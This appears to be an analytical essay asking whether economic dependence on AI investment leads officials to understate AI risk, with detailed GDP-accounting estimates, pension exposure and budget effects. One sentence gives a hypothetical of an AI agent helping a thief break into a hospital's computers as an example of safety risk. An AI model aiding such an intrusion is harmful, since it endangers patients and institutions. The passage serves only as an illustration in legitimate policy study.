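# Economic dependence on AI investment and official optimism about AI risk

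## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

By 2026, artificial intelligence had become one of the main things American companies spend money on. AI capital spending is money spent on data centers, chips, networking and power supply for AI. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centers and rent out computing. The boom raised share prices, and with them the retirement savings of many people who never chose to invest in AI.

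Over the same period, researchers and the heads of AI companies warned that the technology could cause serious harm. Governments have to decide how seriously to take those warnings while their economies rely on the AI industry. This raises the suspicion that dependence on AI leads officials to understate its dangers, much as, on a common account, exposure to housing and banking led officials to understate the risks in those sectors before the 2008 crisis.

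The claim has three parts: the economy comes to depend on AI investment, officials would suffer if that investment fell, and they therefore judge, describe or regulate AI risk too leniently. If any part is false, the claim fails, though officials might still be lenient for some other reason.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, wrote in May that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). Sacks asserts dependence and treats it as a reason to continue, but his remark contains no estimate of how dangerous AI is. A minister can believe the danger is real and still choose to continue because he thinks a slump would be worse. That is a trade-off, and others can dispute how he weighs the two. Official optimism is a judgment, statement or decision by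 a public official that treats a risk as smaller than the available evidence supports. For example, a health minister might call a flu season mild while hospitals are filling up.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one way a trade-off can turn into optimism. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI. He argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the most visible costs of restraint grow, even if the risks of carrying on outweigh them. Officials would see share prices fall immediately, but they would never see a disaster that restraint had prevented.

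### Dependence and exposure

Economic dependence on AI is the extent to which growth, wealth, pensions, credit or tax revenue would fall if AI investment fell. Economists often assess it by looking at contribution to growth, which is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that national accounts attribute to one kind of spending. If a household's income rises by $2,000 and $1,500 of that comes from one person's overtime, overtime contributed three quarters of the rise but may still be a small part of the household's income. Share of growth is easily confused with share of GDP. Asianet Newsable, covering a post by Sacks in November 2025, put AI investment at nearly half of American GDP, when the figure was half of GDP growth.

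Falling share prices also affect the economy through the wealth effect, in which households spend less when their assets lose value. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the standard estimate that spending falls by about two cents for each dollar of share wealth lost. On that estimate, a $10 trillion fall would cut spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP, which Bivens thinks would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. So dependence may be much weaker than Sacks's remark implies, unless the losses spread. The risk that losses in one part of the financial system will disrupt the whole economy is called systemic risk.

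An economy can depend on an industry without any particular official being harmed by its decline, so an official's exposure needs separate evidence. Trump does seem heavily exposed. In November 2025 he took credit for that year's stock market performance, according to AP's *Trump's economy depends on AI for growth*. That will make it hard for him to disown a fall in the market. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a rough model on an investor's blog, estimates that the S&P 500 would immediately drop by between 19% and 36% after a pause, depending on how central AI is to share values and how much of AI's value needs new training runs. The inputs are guesses, but an official considering a pause would have few better estimates to use.

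In the longer term, the state itself could become exposed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) sets out the theory that if AI systems come to produce much of a country's output, and therefore much of its tax revenue, the government relies less on its citizens and more on AI profits, as oil-funded governments rely on oil. For now, exposure varies widely among officials. A career analyst with a secure post has far less to lose from a crash than a president facing an election, and a good test can use that difference.

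### Safety risk and financial risk

"AI risk" can mean safety risk or financial risk, and the same person can be frank about one while dismissing the other. Safety risk is the risk that AI systems cause serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A small example is an AI agent that helps a thief break into a hospital's computers. Financial risk is the risk that AI investments lose value and damage the wider economy, as when a pension fund buys chipmaker shares at their peak price and later has to cut its payouts.

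Official bodies have been fairly open about financial risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, lists the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the Federal Reserve among those that have flagged the AI boom as a possible threat to global growth. Outside government, Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, is alarmed about a crash but scornful of fears about catastrophe in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. The scorn is based on a low estimate of what the models can do, which they have since exceeded, but the two views are consistent.

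Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closer to doing the opposite. In late June 2026 he praised the largest technology firms for investing $750 billion in AI that year, and he did not publicly suggest there was a bubble. Yet Mueller (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that he had spent the spring pressing for a more active policy on the models themselves, after banks warned him that advanced AI could leave payment systems open to attack.

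If a Treasury secretary said that AI shares were overpriced, it would affect their price more directly than almost anything the secretary could say about losing control of AI. A safety warning affects share prices mainly if investors expect strict rules to follow. Economic dependence should therefore make officials at least as guarded about financial risk as about safety risk. If an official warns freely of a bubble but dismisses the risk of losing control of AI, dependence is a poor explanation for that dismissal.

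### Belief, statement and decision

Officials' beliefs, statements and actions can differ, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers*, published by the Washington news outlet NOTUS in July 2026, described a draft paper by career Treasury analysts on the risk of an AI bubble. The paper compared parts of the AI market to the dotcom boom and warned that a downturn would spread through the whole economy. A spokesperson called the findings unvetted and gave the official position that AI would be "a key driver of America's new Golden Age". The episode shows that some Treasury staff had written a more pessimistic assessment, but it doesn't show that Treasury Secretary Bessent disbelieved the official position, because the analysts and the spokesperson are different people.

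On safety risk, Trump and Bessent would seem more dismissive if judged by their speeches alone than their decisions suggest. Trump said in September 2026 that all the country needed was a smart president, and he called the AI companies' concerns a hoax (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Three months earlier, his administration had barred two advanced models made by the AI company Anthropic for a couple of weeks, over fears that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports Bessent's complaint in October about "alarmism without solutions" from AI leaders, but it also describes an American plan to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents.

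The mismatch can also go the other way. Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to act against a firm even though the rules or the facts call for action. For example, a health inspector who finds mice in the only restaurant in town might give the owner another month. An AI regulator that spoke gravely about danger but never opened a case would be optimistic in its actions but not in its statements.

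Belief is the hardest of these to observe. A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is comfortable or useful. A driver who is late for work might decide that a rattle in the engine is nothing and tell the passengers so. Another driver might know what the rattle means, tell the passengers not to worry, and still visit a garage that evening. The passengers hear much the same thing from both. Private papers and testimony can distinguish motivated belief from insincere reassurance, but for AI there is little of either so far. Campaigners against advanced AI report in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* that they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their systems under control. This is evidence about belief, but it comes from people with a case to make and doesn't show why the policymakers think so.

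### Why a stake in AI can also favor caution

A town that depends on a nuclear plant for its income has a strong reason to want the plant safe, and some of the economics of AI safety follows the same reasoning. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety so that it can charge more. Competition among those businesses generally raises the investment further. The model assumes that the businesses are all alike, and it covers firms, not governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also acknowledges that a risky release could damage a company's reputation, but it gives more space to the opposite pressure. Where being first is an advantage, it says, markets tend to reward risk-taking, and delayed and uncertain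 harms get too little attention. It also found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

Governments have a further reason for care, because they would pay for much of the damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the state as society's insurer of last resort, since it cannot credibly promise to withhold help in a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two conditions under which AI companies could count on such help: a catastrophe large enough to force an emergency response, and an industry that seems critical enough to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. Because economic dependence on AI investment helps to meet the second condition, it gives the companies a reason to take less care and the government a reason to demand more care from them.

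Bessent's turn toward a more active policy fits the cautious pattern. The danger was concrete, it fell within his department's duties, and it threatened systems such as Fedwire, which moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Officials are probably more tempted to protect confidence when the harm is distant or disputed and the precaution would slow growth before the next election. Anyone who makes the claim has to state these conditions in advance, because economic dependence can't explain either a crackdown or inaction if it fits both equally well.

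### Rival explanations

Rivalry with China is the reason American officials give most readily. Bessent said in June that he had told other G7 leaders that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", after they raised safety and job loss. Most of those leaders govern countries with far less AI investment, so their greater worry fits economic dependence, but it fits rivalry equally well, since none of their countries is in the lead. Officials' response to a proposed joint slowdown would help distinguish the two motives. Those motivated by rivalry should accept a verified agreement that also bound China, while those motivated by dependence should still resist it because spending would fall anyway. Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China. That counts a little against rivalry being the only motive, although he would say the same if he didn't trust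 any such deal.

Some officials simply dislike regulation, which could explain their opposition to AI rules. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws said that companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Sacks, defending that policy at Davos the next month, also attacked a proposed Californian tax on billionaires, according to Fortune (2026). Such officials should also oppose rules for industries that add nothing to growth, and should have opposed AI rules before the boom. If economic dependence were the cause, their position should harden as spending grows. Instead, the administration loosened its policy early, when Trump revoked his predecessor's AI directive soon after taking office in January 2025, and tightened it somewhat in mid-2026, when far more money was at stake. But a dislike of regulation explains some people's positions badly. Democrats are not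 known for a general hostility to rules, yet AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that in 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor that they were "very concerned" about what a bill on catastrophic AI risks would do to the state's "innovation economy", and that he vetoed it.

If lobbying and donations explain official optimism, it should be concentrated among officials who met with the companies or received their money. Central bankers and career staff, whom lobbyists reach less easily and donors not at all, should then remain realistic about the risks, whereas dependence would affect anyone who answers for the economy. Barnett treats company influence as a separate obstacle to restraint for much this reason. In practice the two can merge. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, describes the pitch to politicians: do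 you really want to preside over a huge stock market crash? Quartz reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has gone further, suggesting that OpenAI may be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government has to rescue it. Sacks and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both ruled out a bailout. If Warren is right, lobbyists partly create the dependence, and it would be a mistake to attribute the optimism to only one of the two.

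The effect of officials' own shareholdings is easier to isolate, at least where the law makes them disclose what they own. Researchers can compare colleagues who have the same duties but different portfolios, or one person's views before and after a sale. Sacks's case allows a crude comparison of this kind. By May 2026 he no longer held the job in which he would have had to deal with a slump, and his view had not softened. This suggests that his view came from his investments, his politics or his honest opinion rather than the pressures of office, but the evidence is weak because he is only one person and may still want to influence the president.

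Finally, the officials may be sincere and right. Doubt about extreme AI risk does not require a stake in AI. For example, Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, treats talk of future catastrophe as a way for companies to fend off regulation, and writes for AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group with no stake in high share prices. A sincere reader of the evidence should sometimes overestimate the risk and sometimes underestimate it, and should change position when the evidence changes, while someone with a motivated belief mostly underestimates it. Because nobody yet knows how large the safety risk is, whether an official is too lenient has to be judged by comparison with something else, such as the views of the official's own staff, independent scientific assessments, or what the same person said before the investment arrived.

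Timing alone cannot show that economic dependence causes official optimism, because more capable models attract more investment and also create more danger. Official language can also shift for reasons common to many countries. A Lawfare history of the G7's work on AI describes a 2023 code of conduct that heavily emphasized risk, followed in 2024 by equal attention to benefits. To attribute such a shift to economic dependence, one would have to show that it went furthest in the countries with the most AI investment.

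### Which evidence bears on which link

National accounts provide a test of dependence because they show how much growth accompanies AI investment and how much might have happened without it. Records of share ownership and lending are also evidence about dependence, and they provide a partial test of exposure because they show which voters, pension funds and treasuries stand to lose. Theories of motivated belief, regulatory capture and electoral pressure cannot confirm that exposure leads to leniency, but they explain how it could and what evidence each mechanism would leave.

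Inquiries into the 2008 crisis examined leniency after the outcome was known, and investigators could read the emails and minutes, so they are the best source on what officials believed. Statistical studies test most directly whether economic exposure leads to leniency, because they compare officials who have an economic stake with officials who have none, but they cover other industries. For AI, the evidence of leniency comes from officials' public statements and from their decisions when a safety measure would have reduced growth, as in the Californian veto.

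## How much economic growth rests on AI investment

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. The American national accounts add it up according to who buys the output:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is what households spend. Investment is mainly what businesses spend on buildings, equipment, software and research, plus new housing and changes in stocks of unsold goods. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, subtracts imports because they are produced abroad but already included in the other terms. If a hyperscaler buys a $1 million server from a factory in Mexico and pays an American crew $50,000 to install it, investment rises by $1,050,000, imports rise by $1 million, and GDP rises by the $50,000 of work done in America.

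A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate, so a small category can contribute a lot if it grows fast enough. In the first quarter of 2026, business investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 67.4% (the growth if the quarter's pace lasted a year). That contributed 0.58 percentage points to GDP growth, according to CEPR, a Washington think tank, which implies that this investment was only about 1% of GDP. Software investment, which is more than twice as large, grew at 22.6% and contributed 0.51 points.

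BEA sorts spending by type of product, not purpose, so none of these categories is called AI. A receptionist's desktop and a server used to train a chatbot both count as computers and peripheral equipment. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve had to infer AI's part from several broad categories, and they note that economists have no agreed way of doing this.

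Company reports give total capital spending, which includes data centers abroad and spending unrelated to AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, counted $245 billion of capital spending by large technology companies in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also spends heavily on warehouses and delivery. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, adds up spending inside the United States on data center construction, computers and communications equipment. He gets about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, though businesses would have bought much of that equipment without an AI boom.

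### From three quarters to one third

The claim that AI made up three quarters of American growth, which Sacks repeated in May, is based on the first estimate for the first quarter of 2026. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 2.0%. Consumption contributed 1.08 points and private investment 1.48, as Bove reported. Net exports (exports minus imports) subtracted 1.3 points, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). That leaves about 0.7 points for government spending, which was recovering from a shutdown.

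Within investment, information-processing equipment contributed 0.83 points, software 0.51, and research and development 0.18, according to a breakdown of the BEA data on the economics blog MishTalk. Together they contributed 1.52 points, or 76% of 2.0. This is slightly more than private investment contributed as a whole, because housing and factory construction fell.

The three-quarters figure for AI's share of growth is arithmetically correct, but it is easy to misread as leaving only one quarter for everything else. By the same method, consumption supplied 54% of growth and government spending about 35%. The shares add up to far more than 100% until net exports bring the total back down. Computers led the rise in imports, so the figure includes spending on servers imported from Mexico, for example, but not the subtraction of imports that cancels it.

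Soto and colleagues account for imports. They found that AI added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the quarter, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. BEA had by then revised total growth to 2.1%, so AI accounted for about 35% of it. Combining their figures with the published contributions shows roughly where the gap comes from.

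| Step | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Information equipment, software, and research and development | 1.52 |
| Leave out research and development | −0.18 |
| Leave out information equipment other than computers | −0.25 |
| Add data centers and power facilities (a remainder, which also absorbs data revisions) | +0.09 |
| Subtract net imports of computers and parts | −0.45 |
| Federal Reserve economists' estimate | 0.73 |

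Imports explain a little over half of the difference, and most of the rest comes from using narrower categories. The narrower categories are mostly an improvement, because the broader ones count drug trials as research and development, and photocopiers and medical instruments as information equipment. But Soto and colleagues also miss some AI spending. They exclude communications equipment because it includes mobile phones and broadcast transmitters, though it also includes the networking gear inside data centers.

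Other choices push their estimate up. They count all software, including payroll programs that have nothing to do with AI. They also subtract only part of the computer imports, because households buy some of those computers and BEA records such purchases as consumption. They have no direct figure for the business part, so they approximate it:

weight = capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

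If the country imported $90 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, the weight would be 60%, and the calculation would subtract only 60% of the computer imports. In a data center boom, businesses probably buy most of the additional computers. If so, the subtraction is too small, and AI's contribution was below 0.73 points.

The underlying data are also less certain than a figure with two decimal places suggests. BEA based its April estimate of computer investment on import figures and its software estimate on what it called "a judgmental trend", so about a third of the 1.52 points was an extrapolation.

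The result also varies widely from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, spending in the Federal Reserve economists' categories contributed 0.75 points, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving only 0.14. A study by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, covered by Fortune (2026), found that imports of AI-related products had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports.

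US economic growth reached 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, almost twice the rate of the quarter before. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported from the first estimate that computer investment had risen at a 37.4% annual rate. When BEA raised its growth figure from 3.4% to 4.3% in November, Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the change to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending. But in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and semiconductors. By that calculation, AI's direct contribution to growth that quarter was close to zero. Chinn's estimate is low because he leaves out data center buildings and subtracts semiconductors,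 which Soto and colleagues do not.

### Estimates under other definitions

Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier smooths out some of these swings. Knightley (2026), of the Dutch bank ING, made this comparison for the second quarter of 2026 in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* Technology investment accounted for 50% of growth when he included all information-processing equipment, software and data center construction, and 44% when he counted only computers and software. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips brought the share down to 36%. Knightley puts AI's share at about a third, because some of the spending is on ordinary office technology. He subtracts fairly little for imports, partly because he adjusts for the steep rise in chip prices, which made the import bill grow faster than the quantity of chips imported.

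Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a lower share of growth, around 20% for the first nine months of 2025. They count information-processing equipment and software and subtract technology imports. In the first quarter, when companies were rushing to import equipment ahead of tariffs, the subtraction cut the contribution from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. Consumer spending added more to growth than technology did in every quarter.

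They also give reasons why 20% may be too low. Statisticians may record some AI servers as supplies that a business uses up rather than as investment. American chip designers also earn money on hardware made abroad, and the accounts may not fully record those earnings as exports. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI contributed 0.4 points to growth in 2025 as officially measured, and 0.6 points with the equipment fully counted. Either figure contradicts the view, which Morningstar describes as common among sophisticated observers, that imports completely canceled out AI investment that year.

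Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global give a much higher figure, attributing 80% of growth in final private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related technology. They define that category broadly, including research, power construction and all information equipment. Final private domestic demand leaves out trade, government and inventories, so imports are not subtracted. The 80% is therefore a share of growth in what American households and businesses bought, much of which was made abroad.

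The research group Epoch AI measures the buildout as a share of GDP, not of GDP growth. It takes investment in computers above the 2015–2022 trend, then adds data center construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. It leaves out software and doesn't subtract imports. Measuring from a trend removes most ordinary office computers, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it can overstate AI spending if companies are buying more computers for other reasons, or understate it if they are cutting other purchases to pay for AI. Furman uses nearly the same definition and puts the extra spending at 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

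### Shares of a small total

In 2025 Furman produced the most quoted figure, that information-processing equipment and software had supplied 92% of growth in the first half of that year. The share was high partly because growth was weak. On the data then available, GDP shrank at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of about 1.6%, so this spending contributed about 1.5 percentage points. If the economy had been growing at 4%, the same contribution would have been about 37% of growth, which would not have suggested that the rest of the economy had stopped growing.

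Shares of growth calculated for a single quarter can be absurd. In Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, technology investment net of imports added almost 0.3 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 while GDP fell by 0.6%, so its share of growth was about minus 50%. BEA has since revised that quarter to growth of 0.1%, which would make the same contribution nearly 300% of growth.

Revisions to GDP growth have also moved the three-quarters figure. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) shows growth in the first quarter of 2026 revised from 2.0% to 1.6% and then to 2.1%, the last change mainly because BEA lowered its estimate of imports. In September BEA raised growth again, to 2.5%. If AI's contribution had stayed at 1.52 points, its share of growth would have gone from 76% to 95%, then to 72% and 61%. These shares are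 illustrative, since BEA revises the investment figures too, but they show how far the share can move without any change in AI spending. Percentage points are therefore a safer measure of dependence than shares.

### Growth without the boom

Even an accurate estimate of AI's contribution to growth doesn't show how much growth would have been lost without AI. Fortune (2025) mentioned concerns that the economy could have slipped into recession in 2025 without technology investment. That reasoning subtracts the data centers and assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. Furman therefore qualified his 92% figure, noting that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other parts of the economy would have grown more. If a company decides not to build a data center, the electricians who would have wired it can work on apartments, and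 someone else can borrow the money.

There is some evidence that AI has displaced other investment. Furman calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes builders who can't find construction workers, and computer prices rising at a 13.1% annual rate after decades of decline. He also says the interest rate on ten-year government debt has risen about one percentage point in the past year, and that AI spending is generally blamed for most of the rise, though he isn't sure he agrees.

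Some of the weakness elsewhere in the economy has causes other than AI. Baker adds that deportations have worsened the shortage of construction workers, and Knightley links the fall in other technology construction to the end of federal subsidies for chip factories. But if even part of the weakness is due to AI, subtracting AI's contribution from growth overstates how much growth the country would lose without it.

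In a 2026 analysis, Furman simulated the effect of data center spending above its earlier trend. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. The extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the model, the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which reduces housing and other spending that depends on borrowing.

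By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout had left GDP about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been and the unemployment rate about 0.1 percentage points lower. The GDP gain built up over roughly two years, so it added less than 0.2 percentage points to growth each year. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the buildout doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6%. If the spending and the share gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, which is well short of a recession.

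This is a better guide to dependence than any of the shares, but as Furman says, it's one model. The model leaves out software, which supplied a third of the 1.52 points, and any productivity gains from using AI. Panday and Gruenwald, who included software and research, estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than it would have been if such spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Their article doesn't mention adjusting for lower interest rates or for other investment taking AI's place, so their figure may be too high.

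Chinn reaches a conclusion close to Furman's with a shorter argument. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), he reasons that if investment and imports have similar knock-on effects on the economy, losing both at once would leave GDP roughly unchanged, apart from the effect of lower share prices. He thinks that effect alone would not make growth negative. But he warns that a disorderly fall in the markets would create uncertainty and reduce spending further, and he says he is unsure of the outcome.

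### How much dependence the figures establish

Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow even from the simplest version of the accounts. Without AI's contribution of 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, and with nothing replacing it, the economy would still have grown at about 1.4%. Any replacement would have made the loss smaller. The American economy depends on AI investment in that it would grow more slowly for a year or two without it, but the spending itself is a modest part of what keeps the economy growing.

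Sacks was also talking about stopping progress in AI, which is different from switching off the data centers. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Assuming the equipment is fully used at current prices, they expect that sales of computing and AI services could soon add to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment. If they are right, halting the training of more capable models would leave a good deal of income in place for as long as customers kept paying for the existing ones. Their forecast also implies that dependence on AI could outlast the construction boom, because more of GDP would come from running data centers and less from building them.

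Other countries also depend on American AI investment. The servers the United States imported in 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, and each purchase adds to the exporting country's GDP. A cross-country test of whether dependence makes officials lenient should therefore count each country's sales to the AI industry as well as the data centers it builds.

National accounts show that the economy's dependence on AI investment is very different from what people commonly believe. This makes officials' motives harder to study, because an official who believes that AI supplies three quarters of growth has the same motive to protect it as if the figure were true. The accounts contain no evidence about officials' beliefs or motives.

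## Who would lose if AI investments fell in value

Data center spending supports only a modest part of American growth, but a fall in the value of AI companies would hurt people not involved in building data centers. Shareholders would lose first, including everyone who saves through a whole-market index fund.

### Share indexes and the funds that copy them

A share index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies, weights each company by its market value. An index fund buys all the companies in those proportions. When one company's shares rise faster than the rest, its weight in the fund grows without anyone deciding to buy more of it. Suppose a fund holds $25 of AI shares and $75 of other shares. If the AI shares triple in price and the others don't move, AI shares will make up half of the fund.

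AI companies made up around a quarter of the S&P 500 in 2022 and around half by June 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The S&P 500 accounts for about half the value of the world's listed shares, so American AI companies make up roughly a quarter of a fund that tracks the whole world, before counting Asian chipmakers such as Samsung. AI companies' weight could rise further if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, as the Bank expects, because index funds would have to buy those shares once the companies joined an index.

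A collapse in AI's prospects would not wipe out half the index, though, because the Bank counts the whole of each AI company. Its total includes all of Alphabet, even the search advertising business, which made large profits long before the AI boom. The Bank identifies AI companies by looking at what AI-focused investment funds hold.

Chipmakers depend on the boom more directly. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers chip companies, rose 97% in roughly the first half of 2026. Expected profits have risen too. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), summarizing the Federal Reserve's November findings, reported that American share prices had fallen over the past year relative to analysts' profit forecasts, though they were still high by historical standards. Their prices are therefore easier to justify than they were, if the forecasts come true, but the Bank of England considers those forecasts highly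 uncertain.

A fall that began with chipmakers might spread to other shares. On one of the Bank's measures, which compares share prices with past earnings and with bond yields, American shares look almost as expensive as they did in the dotcom bubble. Even without the 30 most AI-related companies, they look about as expensive as at any time since 2007.

Borrowed money would make a fall steeper. Some funds use debt to double the daily return on a group of shares. If such a fund has $100 of investors' money, it holds $200 of shares. A 10% fall cuts the shares to $180 and the investors' money to $80, so the fund must sell $20 of shares to bring its holdings back to twice the investors' money. These sales push prices down further. American funds of this type hold only about $200 billion, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds, but hedge funds have also been borrowing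 more. The Bank's supervisors estimate that hedge funds' share-trading balances with their brokers rose by around 40% in a year.

In a small test of these risks in November 2026, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week before prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England found that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had amplified the recent swings, but that the effects on other markets were limited.

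### Retirement savings

How much a retiree would lose depends on the kind of pension. In a defined contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), the worker owns the investments and bears any loss. In a defined benefit plan, the employer promises a set income and has to put in more money if the investments fall short. When the employer is a city or a state, taxpayers provide the extra money.

The table uses the Bank of England's proportions to estimate roughly how much would be lost if AI shares halved in price and everything else kept its value.

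| Investor | American AI companies as a share of the portfolio | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Saver with everything in an S&P 500 fund | 50% | 25% |
| Saver with 60% in an S&P 500 fund and 40% in bonds | 30% | 15% |
| Fund with 70% in shares from around the world | 17.5% | about 9% |
| Fund with 40% in shares from around the world | 10% | 5% |

The third row resembles Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil and gas income abroad and aims to keep about 70% of it in shares. It owns small stakes in thousands of companies, so its holdings look much like a world index. The fourth row is closer to a large public pension fund such as CalPERS, which serves California's public employees and owns property, bonds and private companies as well as listed shares. Listed AI shares make up a smaller part of its portfolio, but private investments can also carry AI risk.

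The assumption that everything else keeps its value is optimistic. In July the Bank of England published a stress scenario in which investors lose confidence in AI's profits and the American share market falls by 45% over six quarters. If AI shares halved, the rest of the S&P 500 would have to fall by 40% to produce that drop. A fund with the same mix of assets as Norway's would lose about 16% if only American shares fell that much, and about 32% if markets elsewhere fell as far.

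AI companies make up much less of British share indexes than of American ones, but British savers are still exposed to them because defined contribution workplace pensions usually put members into global funds unless they choose otherwise. Older defined benefit schemes hold mostly bonds, so a fall in AI shares affects them less than changes in interest rates and in the finances of the companies whose debt they own.

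Dollar totals also exaggerate what a typical voter would lose. Rich households own most shares, and a 30-year-old with a small 401(k) has decades to recover. People about to retire with large balances in shares would have the most reason to be angry at their government.

### Public budgets

California's budget is unusually sensitive to share prices. The state taxes gains from selling shares at the same rates as wages, and it taxes company shares as pay when employees receive them. An engineer who receives 1,000 shares has $200,000 of taxable pay if the share price is $200, but $100,000 if it is $100.

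Taxable gains can shrink much faster than prices do. If an investor buys a share for $100 and sells it for $150, the gain is $50. If the price falls 20% to $120 before the sale, the gain is only $20, which is 60% less. Investors can also postpone selling, or set losses on some shares against gains on others. After the dotcom crash, taxable gains collapsed and California's budget went into crisis. Voters removed Governor Gray Davis in 2003, though they also blamed him for the electricity shortages of 2000 and 2001. A crash would also hurt California through its pension funds, because public employers would have to contribute more in later years.

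Norway is better protected. A fiscal guideline limits what the government withdraws from its fund to about 3% of the fund's value in a typical year, so a $100 billion loss lowers the limit by only about $3 billion a year. The government can also spread the adjustment over several years.

South Korea is exposed mainly through its exports. AI spending in the United States has supported export-led growth in East Asia, and a fall in that spending would cut the profits of Samsung and SK Hynix, Korea's two big memory chip makers. In 2023, when memory prices fell, both companies' chip businesses made heavy losses and the government collected far less corporate tax than it had budgeted for. That slump had little to do with AI, but it shows how quickly falling chip profits can reduce tax revenue. Samsung is also one of the largest companies on the Korean share market, so a fall in AI spending would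 reduce Korean savings too.

Finance ministries elsewhere have a less obvious stake, through the cost of public debt. The Bank of England reports that investors expect AI to raise growth and so make government debts easier to carry. Leaving aside new deficits, the debt ratio changes each year by roughly:

change in debt-to-GDP ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt-to-GDP ratio

A government that owes 100% of GDP and pays 4% interest keeps its debt-to-GDP ratio steady if the economy grows by 4% in cash terms. If growth is 3.5%, the ratio rises by half a percentage point every year. Lenders might also ask for higher interest if they stopped believing in AI-driven growth.

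However, the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital. If so, an AI slump would relieve some of that pressure. In the July stress scenario, government debt ratios rose, but the markets for American and British government bonds continued to work normally.

### What a $10 trillion loss would do to spending

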